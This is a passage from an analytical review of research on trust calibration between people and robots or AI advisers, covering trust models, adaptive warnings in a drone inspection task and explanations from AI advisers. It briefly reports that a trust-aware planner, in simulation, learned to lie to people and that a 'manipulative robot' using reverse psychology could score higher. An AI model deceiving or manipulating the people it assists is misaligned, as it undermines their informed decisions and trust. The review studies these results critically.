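In the bottom row, the manipulative robot scores 110 points more than the honest one if distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told, and 98 points less if they use their own judgment. Manipulation therefore helps only if at least 47% of distrustful people do the opposite, which seems like a lot. Adding the trust bonus lowers the score by 65 points when the reverse-psychology assumption is right and raises it by 46 when it is wrong. For people who use their own judgment, though, a robot that correctly assumes they do so scores higher than one with the bonus.

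The assumption matters much less when people start with a trust level of 0.67. The scores for a given kind of person then differ by at most 18 points, because people mostly follow the advice and the rule for distrustful behavior rarely applies.

This is a better test than the simulations of the table-clearing robot and the rover, because the simulated person doesn't always behave as the planner assumes. It's still partly circular, since the robot and the simulated person use the same rule for how trust changes. That rule depends only on whether the advice was right, so final trust is the same in both columns.

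In a study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), 38 people played seven games of joint pursuit with a robot. The team earned less and completed fewer tasks when the robot was wrong about its partner's attitude to risk, both with real people and in simulation.

### How well the models predict individuals

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the trust rule from the advice simulation on 39 people who had worked with threat-detecting drones. For each person, they used data from the other 38 to set the starting values, then adjusted them using the person's own ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which they had modified to use the same information.

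That result is for a simulated person who rates their trust after each of the first ten tasks and every tenth task after that. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second task and 0.085 with one every 25 tasks. People doing urgent work are unlikely to stop often for a questionnaire.

The average error also doesn't show the large differences between people. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 sites with a drone's advice and found a typical error of 0.127. They sorted the participants into three types, as Guo and Yang had done. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust to the system's successes and failures much as the model predicts, "disbelievers" report low trust throughout, and "oscillators" report widely swinging trust.

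In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) found the same types of trust dynamics among 130 people who used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time.

| Type | People | Typical prediction error | Followed advice without checking | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 42% | 1,082 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 18% | 963 |
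| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 40% | 1,087 |

An error of 0.243 is a serious problem for a planner like Guo and colleagues', which can change its advice when trust crosses 0.5. But although the oscillators' trust ratings swung a lot, on average they followed the detector about as often as the Bayesian decision makers and scored about the same. If a robot only has to predict whether people will accept its advice, it might do better to predict reliance directly.

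The three types partly reflect the method, because the researchers grouped people by their average trust and by the model's prediction error. An oscillator is by definition someone the model predicts badly. All three studies come from overlapping teams. Chung and Yang mention two studies by other researchers that used different measures and each found two types.

It's also hard to tell in advance which type someone is. Chung and Yang trained a program to predict this from questionnaires about personality and expectations, and it was right 70% of the time. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would be just as accurate, since 70% of the 130 participants were that type. The researchers say their program was fairly good at identifying the two rarer types, which that guess would always miss.

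### Simulated gains beside measured ones

The 2024 chapter on value alignment by Bhat and colleagues reports both a simulation and an experiment with the same kind of robot, so the two can be compared directly. The simulated people had trust settings taken from participants in an earlier study, and the robot had to estimate those settings as it went. The simulation predicted that in dangerous missions, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.5 on health would lose the trust of people who cared more about health, while an adaptive robot would keep it.

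The 24 participants did trust the adaptive robot more, but their mission scores did not clearly improve. The simulation results did not indicate this in advance because the researchers reported only effects on trust.

### The case for simulation

Simulation takes far less time and money than an experiment with people. The full comparison by Guo and colleagues covers 32 combinations of settings with 10,000 missions each, which would take people more than 50,000 hours to play at ten minutes a mission. Zhang and Soh similarly note that good models of human behavior usually need a lot of interaction data, which is costly to collect.

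Simulation also lets designers find problems safely, before they build anything. Guo and colleagues found in simulation that their robot would lie to people. Bhat and colleagues found the less obvious problem that trust can stay low even when the person and the robot are both extremely cautious. The robot recommends protection because protection is wise on average, but the person judges each recommendation by what happened, and usually nothing did.

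These are good reasons to simulate first, and they are strongest when a simulation reveals a failure. If a robot lies under one plausible model of people, that problem is worth fixing even if the model is only roughly right. A simulated gain of 0.29 points is much less reliable, because it could disappear if the model is slightly wrong.

Some researchers check their simulated people against real data. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* compares its simulated effects with published ones and reports that four of eight influences on trust matched and that the rankings of all eight agreed strongly. The simulated robot that was trusted most was unreliable and had the worst team performance. This could be a warning about over-trust, but it could also mean that the simulated people don't react to failures as real people do.

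## Warnings shown when the system detects over-trust

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested four warnings in a simulated drone, showing them to people who kept relying on it after its accuracy had dropped sharply. One of the four, a written sentence, clearly changed what people did. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that the warnings worked because they adapted to each person.

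### Potholes in a storm

Participants used a web browser to fly the drone along a road, stopping at checkpoints to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they pressed "Auto" to leave the inspection to the drone or "Manual" to examine the photograph themselves. The researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and a manual one 15, and asked for 22 inspections in eight and a half minutes. They told participants that people get about 75% of inspections right, and that the drone was very reliable but its reliability could change with the weather. Participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct.

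For the first six inspections the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the screen darkened, and the drone's accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed all participants the drone's current reliability throughout.

The detection rule uses four probabilities. $P_{auto}$ and $P_{man}$ are the drone's and the person's actual chances of getting an inspection right, and $P_{trust}$ and $\hat{P}_{man}$ are the person's own estimates of those chances. Over-trust is then

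$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man} \quad\text{and}\quad P_{man} > P_{auto}.$$

A person over-trusts the drone when they think it is better at the job than they are, but it is actually worse. The program couldn't observe this belief, so it inferred it from the person's choice of "Auto". It showed a warning when someone chose "Auto" while the drone was the worse inspector and had done the same in at least one of the previous two inspections.

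This rule detects over-reliance more than over-trust. Someone who knows the drone is worse but uses it because they are short of time gets the same warning as someone who trusts it. A person who thinks the drone is right 80% of the time in the storm over-trusts it badly, but gets no warning if they think they are right 85% of the time and so inspect by hand.

The warning came right after the person pressed "Auto". One group saw a red triangle, another heard a tone falling from 400 to 250 hertz, a third saw a cartoon drone whose eyes showed its state, and a fourth saw a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no warning.

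### What the warnings changed

The researchers compared the groups on the tenth to fifteenth inspections, all of them in the storm. Besides accuracy, they measured sensitivity, written $d'$, which is unrelated to the effect size d. It describes how well a team tells potholes from clean road:

$$d' = z(\text{share of potholes found}) - z(\text{share of clean roads reported as potholes})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve. A team that guesses has a $d'$ of zero, and one that finds 84% of potholes and reports potholes on 16% of clean roads has a $d'$ of about 2.

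| Warning | People | Inspected by hand | Sensitivity $d'$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Written sentence | 29 | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

People who saw the warning sentence inspected by hand far more often than those who got no warning (adjusted p < 0.01), and their sensitivity was higher (adjusted p = 0.04, d = 0.75). The groups that got the other three warnings did not differ significantly from the unwarned group on either measure. Okamura and Yamada emphasize that all four warned groups switched significantly toward manual inspection when the storm came, while the unwarned group's switch was not significant. But the direct comparisons between groups are the better test.

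Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.18), but the group that saw the sentence scored 12 percentage points higher than the group with no warning. The difference in how often the two groups inspected manually predicts a gap of about that size. Manual inspections in the storm were right 86% of the time and automatic ones 50%, so a group that inspects a share $m$ by hand should score $0.86m + 0.50(1-m)$. That gives 58% for the unwarned group and 73% for the group that saw the sentence, close to the actual 60% and 72%. The gain in accuracy is probably real, but six inspections per person are too few to establish it. They are also too few to estimate $d'$ reliably, since only about two of the six would have had a pothole.

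The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 (40%) steered the drone far off the route and ran out of time. The researchers don't report how many people started in each group. If they split the 194 evenly, about ten people dropped out of the group that saw the sentence and about 21 dropped out of the group that saw the triangle. Chance could easily produce differences that large, but the results describe only people who could handle the simulator.

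### How much the adaptation contributed

The researchers conclude that adaptive cues work where a continuous display of reliability fails. Their control group shows that people can ignore such a display, even with thunder in the background. However, the warning sentence differed from the display in more than its timing. It appeared next to the button the person had just pressed and described their choice as poor. No group saw the same sentence at every inspection in the storm or at random moments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of the message.

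The published averages suggest that the timing of the warnings mattered little. People in the four warned groups chose "Auto" in a little over half of the storm inspections, and the program showed a warning about 88% of those times. Warning everyone who chose "Auto" in a storm would have produced almost the same warnings without tracking earlier choices.

An even simpler fixed policy, in which the drone hands every inspection in a storm to the person, would probably have beaten all of these. The drone could have followed this policy because the researchers had written into the program that it was worse than people in bad weather. At the manual accuracy in this experiment, the team would get 86% right, compared with 72% for the group that saw the sentence. In a later test by the same researchers, people who had no automation were right 79% of the time in a storm, which would still be better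 than 72%. Each inspection would take about five seconds longer.

Warnings make more sense when the person knows something the system doesn't, such as how much a few seconds matter that day. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor for how willing the person is to do the job by hand, but did not test this.

### Under-trust and a moving drone

In a second experiment in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) also warned people who inspected by hand when the drone was better. The only type of warning they kept was the written sentence. Seventy people did 24 inspections each, and the weather changed after every eight. The drone was right 88% of the time in clear weather and 50% in storms.

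| Weather | Group | First eight | Middle eight | Last eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, storm, clear | No warning | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| | Warning | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, clear, storm | No warning | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| | Warning | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The table gives the share of inspections people did by hand. In the first scenario, the unwarned group hardly reacted to the storm, while the warned group went from 19% to 50% and back, much as in the original experiment. The researchers tested the changes within each group but not the differences between groups. The published averages and standard errors imply a borderline p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between groups during that storm.

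The evidence on under-trust is weaker. In the second scenario, people who had started in a storm should have moved back to the drone when the sky cleared. The warned group inspected 22% by hand and the unwarned group 32%. With 14 and 21 people in the groups, that difference could easily be due to chance. By the second storm, the unwarned group had also moved to manual inspection, so the warnings may mostly speed up something people learn anyway.

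The first storm in that scenario also shows how noisy $d'$ is. The two groups inspected by hand almost equally often (45% and 46%), yet their sensitivity was 0.88 with warnings and 0.53 without. The researchers credit the warnings, but these could hardly have helped much without changing how often people relied on the drone. The team's two accounts of the experiment also give different values for some results. The warned group's lead in $d'$ during the first scenario's storm is 0.27 in the conference paper and 0.13 in Okamura's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*.

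Okamura and Yamada (2020) report on a visual search task and a real-time navigation task in *IEEE Access*, and again conclude that adaptive cues promote calibration better than continuous information does. In a navigation experiment described in the dissertation, participants had to keep a drone on a 10-kilometer course and could switch at any time between an autopilot and steering with the arrow keys. The program checked who was steering every 0.12 seconds, and treated the person as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had steered for more than half of the past 12 seconds.

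In the dissertation's drone study, under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance. In the first stretch of clear weather, when the autopilot was better than people, the 17 unwarned participants steered by hand 67% of the time and the 15 warned participants did so 51% of the time. Many said in a questionnaire that they took over when the drone seemed about to leave the course. The warned group strayed an average of 2.39 meters from the center line, compared with 3.51 meters for the unwarned group (adjusted p = 0.06). The dissertation gives the effect size as d = 2.77, but the reported averages and standard errors imply about 0.9.

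The autopilot alone strayed 2.72 meters. Participants who received no warnings did worse than this, and those who received warnings did slightly better, by a margin that could be due to chance. Participants could have gained most of the benefit of the warnings by leaving the autopilot on throughout, even during the storm.

### Choosing the moments when a cue will help

A cue wastes a person's attention if it doesn't change what they do. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) present a method that predicts whether a cue will change the person's behavior. Participants were given 60 images of distorted characters, like those websites use to block automated programs. For each image, they chose whether to read the characters themselves or leave the task to a program that was right about half the time. The cue was the program's confidence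 in its answer.

The method uses a neural network that predicts how likely the person is to hand over the image, given everything that has happened so far. It makes one prediction with the cue, $r_{with}$, and one without it, $r_{without}$, and compares both with the program's chance of success, $p$. It shows the cue if

$$|r_{without} - p| - |r_{with} - p| > \text{threshold}.$$

The inequality in the published formula is reversed, which contradicts the researchers' description of the threshold. In one case they describe, the program had an 85.4% chance of reading the image correctly. The network predicted a 34.9% chance that the person would hand the image over without the cue and a 65.7% chance with it. The cue would narrow the gap between the program's chance of being correct and the person's predicted chance of handing over the image from about 51 percentage points to 20, so the method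 showed it, and the person handed over the image.

In the same session, the person had already watched the program fail three times, but the network still predicted about a 96% chance that they would hand over the fifth image, with or without the cue. It therefore showed no cue. The person did the image alone, although the program would have got it right.

Unlike the drone experiments, this study compared the method's cues with randomly timed ones. Fukuchi and Yamada had trained the network on data from 151 people who saw cues at random moments, on anywhere from 0% to 100% of images. They compared these people with 52 new participants whose cues were chosen by the method. The outcome was an F-score, which measures how well people's decisions to hand over images matched the images the program could read.

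As people received fewer cues, the match got worse with random timing but stayed about the same with the method. The difference between the trends was significant (p = 0.007). At high cue rates the two approaches are nearly the same, because there is little choice left about when to give a cue. So the method can get about the same result with fewer cues, which would matter most for a robot that has to speak its warnings aloud.

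The comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the two groups took part at different times. It also doesn't show that the person's history mattered. The program read some kinds of images much better than others, and 21 participants mentioned using features such as a blue background to decide. A fixed rule that showed cues only on the kinds of images where most people misjudge the program might have done as well. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that their network relied too much on how the images looked and too little on what the person had seen.

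A higher F-score also doesn't guarantee a better team result. The method aims for people to rely on the program 70% of the time when it is right 70% of the time. But participants working alone read images correctly 84.4% of the time. If that rate held for such images, relying on the program 70% of the time would lower their accuracy to about 74%. The researchers acknowledge that the method ignores human ability.

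### What happens when warnings repeat

In the first pothole experiment, 48% of the people assigned to the written warning triggered it at the ninth inspection and 7% at the fifteenth. In the second experiment, the rate fell similarly during the storm in the first scenario, from an average of 48% over three inspections to 19% over the next three (p < 0.01).

A warning appears only when someone relies on the drone at the wrong time, so people who ignored the warnings would keep triggering them. Falling rates therefore mean that the warnings were not wearing off. The group with the cartoon drone came closer to a pattern in which people kept triggering warnings, with 53% doing so at the ninth inspection and 63% at the fifteenth, although these rates are imprecise because the group had 19 people. These results do not show whether people habituate over a longer period. A session in the second experiment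 took about nine minutes, and the researchers did not measure attention to each warning.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021), an early online study, found that the effect of repeated messages faded. In each of ten rounds of a search-and-rescue game, people decided whether to accept a robot's findings before seeing them. One group worked with a robot that always earned points but announced from the third round on that it would have trouble identifying targets. After the first announcement, the number of people who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another group had a robot that always lost points and kept apologizing and promising to do better, and the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18. In both groups, people were ignoring the messages after two rounds.

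Everyone in those groups got the messages regardless of their trust, and there was no adaptive group for comparison. The samples were small, and the researchers report no significance tests. The messages were also misleading, because the good robot kept announcing failures that never happened. People may have stopped listening because they had learned that the messages were wrong, and accurate warnings might stay effective for longer.

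A lower warning threshold would catch more over-trust but also produce more false alarms, which people may learn to ignore. Ding and colleagues, whose hiring and legal chatbot warns people when estimated trust and trustworthiness diverge, recommend a lower threshold where the risks are higher. A forced pause is another option, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that pausing for ten seconds when trust was high reduced over-reliance.

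### Knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong

The researchers gave the pothole drone's program correct information about when it was worse than a person, but a real system has to estimate this. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of that estimate matters in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*.

Participants worked through 50 pictures of animals and vehicles with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each picture, the classifier displayed a message indicating whether it needed help, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to step in. One version measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

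In the first round, eight people used both versions, and the classifier made about ten mistakes per session. With the self-assessing version, people let through 2.37 mistakes on average, compared with 4.75 with the ordinary version, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times, compared with 9.37. Team accuracy was 95% rather than 90%, and trust ratings were about 34% higher (d = 1.93). A second round with eight more people gave similar results.

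The participants were all engineers and scientists at the company that ran the study, and all had experience with AI. More importantly, both versions adapted to the person, so the comparison shows the value of an accurate confidence signal but does not test the value of adaptation. In the second round, the researchers replaced a simple rule for when to ask for help with a model that used predicted trust, but they did not run the two side by side with the same people.

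The simple rule in the first round also adapted in a questionable direction, because a person who relied on the classifier too much would get fewer requests for help. The classifier asked for help when its confidence was below 50%, and this threshold dropped by five points each time the person ignored a request. After four ignored requests, a label with 35% confidence would go through without a request. The drone, by contrast, kept warning people until they changed their behavior. The lower threshold would do little harm with the self-assessing version, whose confidence was close to zero for most wrong labels, but it could let more mistakes through with the ordinary version, whose wrong labels often had high confidence.

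## AI advisers that adapt explanations and pace to trust

The pothole drone inferred people's trust from the buttons they pressed, but the AI adviser in Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* used people's own ratings. Depending on the latest rating, the adviser added an explanation, raised doubts about its own answer or made the person wait. Two of the experiments also include an always-on control, which few other studies of trust-aware adaptation have. The adaptive adviser generally outperformed that control, but its gains come from a small part of each session and depend on very few people.

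### Thirty problems and thirty ratings

Each participant worked through 30 problems. Lay people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for an invented patient. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

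On their own, lay people got 67% of the questions right and doctors 74%. The adviser was a program that had the correct answers and made mistakes at random. When it displayed 80% confidence, for example, it had an 80% chance of being right, and overall it was right 71% of the time. Some lay people got an overconfident version, which was right only 64% of the time. Each group had either 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

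Before testing any adaptation, Srinivasan and Thomason looked at how people's trust ratings related to their next decision. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that they had first disagreed with, compared with 40% when their trust was not low. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 8% when it was not high. Across the three task settings, trust ratings correlated with the rate of switching to the adviser's answer at 0.80 to 0.95.

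Those correlations are high partly because the researchers averaged all the decisions made at each trust rating. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and between questions, so a single rating predicts a single decision much less accurately. The correlations also don't show that trust caused the decisions. A doctor's confidence in her own diagnosis, for example, might lead her both to give the adviser a low rating and to keep her answer.

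### Explaining more when trust is low

In the first test of adaptation, one group got no explanations, one always got them, and an adaptive group got them only when a participant's trust rating was 4 or lower. Each explanation supported the adviser's answer in three or four sentences. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations in advance and was instructed to argue convincingly for each option, whether or not it was correct. Anyone who got an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving a final answer.

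When trust was low, people in the adaptive group under-relied on the AI less than people who got no explanations, by 13% to 31% depending on the setting (apparently percentage points). Their final answers were also more accurate, by 10% to 19%. Most of these differences were statistically significant.

People who always saw explanations did not get the same benefit. With the well-calibrated adviser, lay people in this group rejected more correct advice at low trust than those who never saw explanations. Doctors in this group made less accurate decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people in this group saw so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing the explanations. That is plausible, since an adviser that is wrong 29% of the time gives about nine persuasive arguments for wrong answers in a session.

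But always-on explanations did reduce reliance errors at low trust with the overconfident adviser and among the doctors. The benefit disappeared only when the researchers counted all trust levels together. The researchers tested the adaptive group only against the group without explanations. They report no test of adaptive against always-on explanations, the most important comparison for judging whether the timing helped.

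### Raising doubts when trust is high

The next experiment tested the reverse. When trust was 9 or 10, the adviser added a counter-explanation, one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For a boy with a sore throat and a hoarse voice, for example, it would suggest laryngitis but add that pain in one tonsil could point to a more local infection. The control groups again got counter-explanations either never or every time.

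At moments of high trust, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower and accuracy 8% to 20% higher in the adaptive group than in the group that never got counter-explanations (all p < 0.05). The group that always got them gained less, and with the overconfident adviser it did worse at high trust than the group that never got them.

The explanations may have worked differently from how the researchers intended. Counter-explanations reduced total inappropriate reliance (the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate) by up to 36%, but never reduced over-reliance by more than 23%. In at least one setting, then, reading reasons to doubt the adviser must also have made people reject less of its correct advice. Similarly, supporting explanations reduced the total by up to 38% but under-reliance by no more than 31%, so in at least one setting people also accepted less of its wrong advice after reading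 arguments for it.

The explanations seem to have contained useful information. If they had only pushed trust up or down, one kind of error should have fallen and the other risen. A weak argument against a correct answer, or a forced argument for a wrong one, helps a careful reader work out which answer is right. This would also explain why supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident adviser. That adviser was right less often than the people it advised, so persuasion alone should not have made them more accurate.

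If the benefit comes from information, a good fixed format might do as well as an adaptive one. Neither of the always-on controls gave people arguments on both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several formats, assigned to groups of people regardless of their trust, and found that explanations for and against an answer gave the best accuracy with the least false trust. In the same study, people who already knew the answer could check the AI without any explanation, while those who had no idea how to solve the problem did much better with most kinds of explanation than with the answer alone. So an adviser might do better to ask people whether they know the answer than to ask about their trust.

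Srinivasan and Thomason also combined their two cues, giving supporting explanations at low trust and counter-explanations at high trust, but only with the well-calibrated adviser. Across all cases where the person and the adviser initially disagreed, the combined group had the highest accuracy and the lowest inappropriate reliance, among both lay people and doctors. They report no significance test for this comparison.

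### Slowing people down

The 15-second wait makes the explanation results harder to interpret, because no group waited that long without an explanation. Another experiment, with lay people, tested delays alone. When trust was high, the adviser showed its answer and then made people wait 10 seconds before they could decide. The delay reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. Part of the benefit of any cue that slows a trusting person down may therefore come from the extra time.

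When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking appeared for 10 seconds before the answer. The message was false because the program was doing no extra reasoning, and showing it didn't help. This is some evidence that the supporting explanations did more than delay people, although the two waits came at different points. People can think about an answer while they wait only if they have already seen it.

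No control group got a pause on every question, so we can't tell whether the pauses needed to depend on trust. Pausing every time would take 10 seconds of a person's time per question, and it might work just as well or become an annoyance that people learn to ignore.

### A real language model as adviser

The last experiment replaced the simulated adviser with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model much weaker than the ones people commonly use now. The model answered each science question ten times. Its most frequent answer became the advice, and the share of attempts that gave that answer became the displayed confidence. At low trust, people saw the reasoning from one of those attempts. At high trust, they saw the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if any did.

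The adaptive group and the group that got no explanations each had 30 people. The results below cover only moments when trust was below 5 or above 8 and the person had initially disagreed with the model.

| Measure | Trust level | No explanations | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answer | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

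The gains are similar in size to the earlier ones, which is encouraging because nobody wrote these explanations specially for the experiment. But the experiment had no control condition that always showed the explanations, and its design favors a simpler account of the gains than adaptation to trust. The model could show a counter-explanation only when its ten attempts disagreed, which is a sign that its answer may be wrong. Showing the opposing argument whenever the attempts disagreed would use the same information without asking anyone about trust.

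A real adviser's confidence may also be much less useful than the simulated adviser's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players working with 16 AI agents, some built on larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the players and agents disagreed, choosing between them by the agents' stated confidence did little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. None of the agents adapted to trust, so the study shows only how much harder the adviser's task is outside a simulation.

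### How much of a session improves

The headline figures, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% more accuracy, apply to moments of extreme trust. We can estimate the accuracy gain over a whole session. Lay people were right 67% of the time and the well-calibrated adviser 71%, and the adviser's mistakes were random. With two options, a person and the adviser should disagree on about 43% of questions, or 13 of the 30 in a session. If trust was low at a quarter of those, the adaptive explanations affected about three decisions per person. A gain of 10 to 19 percentage points on three decisions adds 0.3 to 0.6 correct answers, or 1 to 2 points out of 100 on the session score.

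A gain of that size could still matter to a hospital, but a group of 30 people is far too small to detect it. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test for differences over whole sessions because the adviser behaved identically in the adaptive and no-explanation groups whenever trust was not low. Random assignment makes the groups comparable over whole sessions, but explanations can change who has low trust, so the people compared at moments selected by trust may no longer be similar.

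Suppose ten people in the group without explanations have low trust. Five are mildly wary and reject 40% of correct advice, and five are deeply wary and reject 80%, so the average is 60%. If explanations raise the mildly wary people's trust ratings above 4 without changing their decisions, only the deeply wary still count as low-trust, and under-reliance at low trust seems to rise to 80%. If explanations instead irritate some fairly trusting people into giving low ratings, under-reliance at low trust seems to fall. This bias affects the always-on group most, because that group received explanations at every trust level.

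The counts also pool decisions from different people, so someone who distrusts the adviser all session contributes many more low-trust decisions than someone who distrusts it briefly. The significance test accounts for similarity among one person's decisions, but the number of people still limits the evidence. In an appendix, Srinivasan and Thomason average each person's decisions first, including only people with at least three relevant decisions. The trends look similar, but at low or high trust most groups have fewer than 10 people left for under-reliance or over-reliance, and fewer than five for the total.

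The experiments also don't seem to be independent. The description of the combined experiment suggests that it reused comparison groups from the earlier experiments. The budget supports this, since paying new participants for every group would have cost about $3,000, and the researchers spent about $2,500 in total. Reusing groups is a sensible way to save money, but if the group without explanations happened to do badly, every adaptive version would look good in comparison.

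There was no yoked control either, so the adaptive group may have beaten the always-on group only because it saw fewer explanations.

### Estimating trust without asking

Asking people to rate their trust after every decision seems to do no harm. Those who did were right in 61.9% of disagreements, compared with 60.2% for those who were never asked. But few doctors would fill in a rating after every patient, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from session records. They tuned their methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others.

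One method keeps a running score $\tau$ between −1 and 1, where $a_t$ is 1 if the adviser was right on question $t$ and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\tau_t = r\,(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

If $r$ is 0.2, a correct answer moves the score from 0 to 0.2, and a mistake on the next question lowers it to −0.04. Other methods use the adviser's recent accuracy, compare it with the person's accuracy, weight each result by the adviser's confidence, or fit a regression to changes in trust.

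| Estimate based on | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for low trust | F1 for high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's accuracy on last five questions | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Adviser's accuracy minus the person's | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Running score weighted by confidence | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Regression on changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

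F1 combines the share of low-trust moments a method detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. A method that detects half of those moments and is right in half of its alarms scores 0.5, and none of these methods scored higher. An adviser using such an estimate would miss many of the moments when an explanation helps and show explanations at many others. Since constant explanations sometimes did harm, the misplaced ones could cancel part of the gain. Nobody has tested the adaptive adviser with estimated trust.

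The running scores and accuracy comparisons don't include whether the person followed the advice, the signal most of the robots in earlier sections relied on. Adding it would help, but probably slowly. Suppose doctors have low trust a quarter of the time. By the rates above, rejecting correct advice multiplies the odds of low trust by 68/40, or 1.7. One rejection raises the chance of low trust from 25% to 36%, and three in a row raise it to 62%. But a doctor is wrong while the adviser is right on only about 18% of problems, so it takes about 16 problems to get three such cases, and trust may change in the meantime.

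Researchers also disagree about whether ratings or behavior is the better measure of trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) uses reliance as its measure because critics consider self-ratings unreliable and open to bias. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which covers real chatbot conversations, notes that the records show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

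*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews several more studies in which people's stated trust did not match their use of a machine's advice, which one team named the "trust reliance paradox". In its own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors in a display, saw a program's recommendation, and could revise their estimate. The experiment measured how far they moved toward the recommendation. For example, someone who moves from 40% to 50% after a recommendation of 60% has gone halfway. For most people, a simple average of their own estimate and the recommendation best described the result, however far apart the two were. This measure gives an adviser more information per decision than a yes or no, but it still measures reliance rather than trust.

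A single behavior can also be an incomplete measure of trust. In the quiz tournaments, teams could mute an AI agent so that it no longer answered on their behalf, but they still saw its suggestions when they worked out answers together. Gor and colleagues note that a team may distrust an agent's judgment about when to answer but still value its knowledge. A system that estimated trust from muting alone would treat such a team as having no use for the agent.

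### Adapting to a tendency to over-rely

An adviser can learn more about a person by giving wrong advice on purpose. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to solve as many logic puzzles as they could about prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Some puzzles, called probes, came with deliberately wrong advice. In a first experiment with 147 people, responses to two easy probes were enough to sort people into heavier and lighter over-reliers with 92% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The over-reliance rates used to check this sorting seem to have included the probes themselves, which may have inflated the accuracy.

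In the main experiment, 526 people answered two probes and then got one of four kinds of help. The researchers had used earlier data to work out a policy for each type of person. The policy for over-reliers showed advice before they answered, but showed none when the AI was uncertain. The policy for other people nearly always showed advice first, even when the AI was uncertain. A mismatched group got the policy meant for the other type, a test of personalization that studies of trust rarely include. The table gives people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

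| Help after the probes | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's type | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Mismatched | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice first, always | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Participants who over-relied on the AI did significantly better with the matched policy than with any other policy. Across all participants, the four policies did not differ significantly (p = 0.11), and the matched policy only equaled constant advice.

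In the table, over-reliers scored +3 with their own policy, and other people who got it, in the mismatched group, scored +8. Giving everyone that policy would therefore average between +5 and +6, compared with +4 for personalization. This difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the other people were also significantly faster with the over-reliers' policy, at 40 seconds per puzzle compared with 51. So the probes identified a real difference between people, but the best fixed policy would have done at least as well without that information.

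That fixed policy works so well because the researchers defined the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong, so hiding uncertain advice hid every serious mistake. Real systems don't have this advantage.

The experiment also found that people's habits depend on the help they get early on. Among people who were not over-reliers, those who got random help accepted 18% of the wrong advice later in the session, compared with 41% for those who got the matched policy. The policy seems to have made them rely more on the AI than the probes had suggested, so a trait measured in the first six minutes may not last the whole session.

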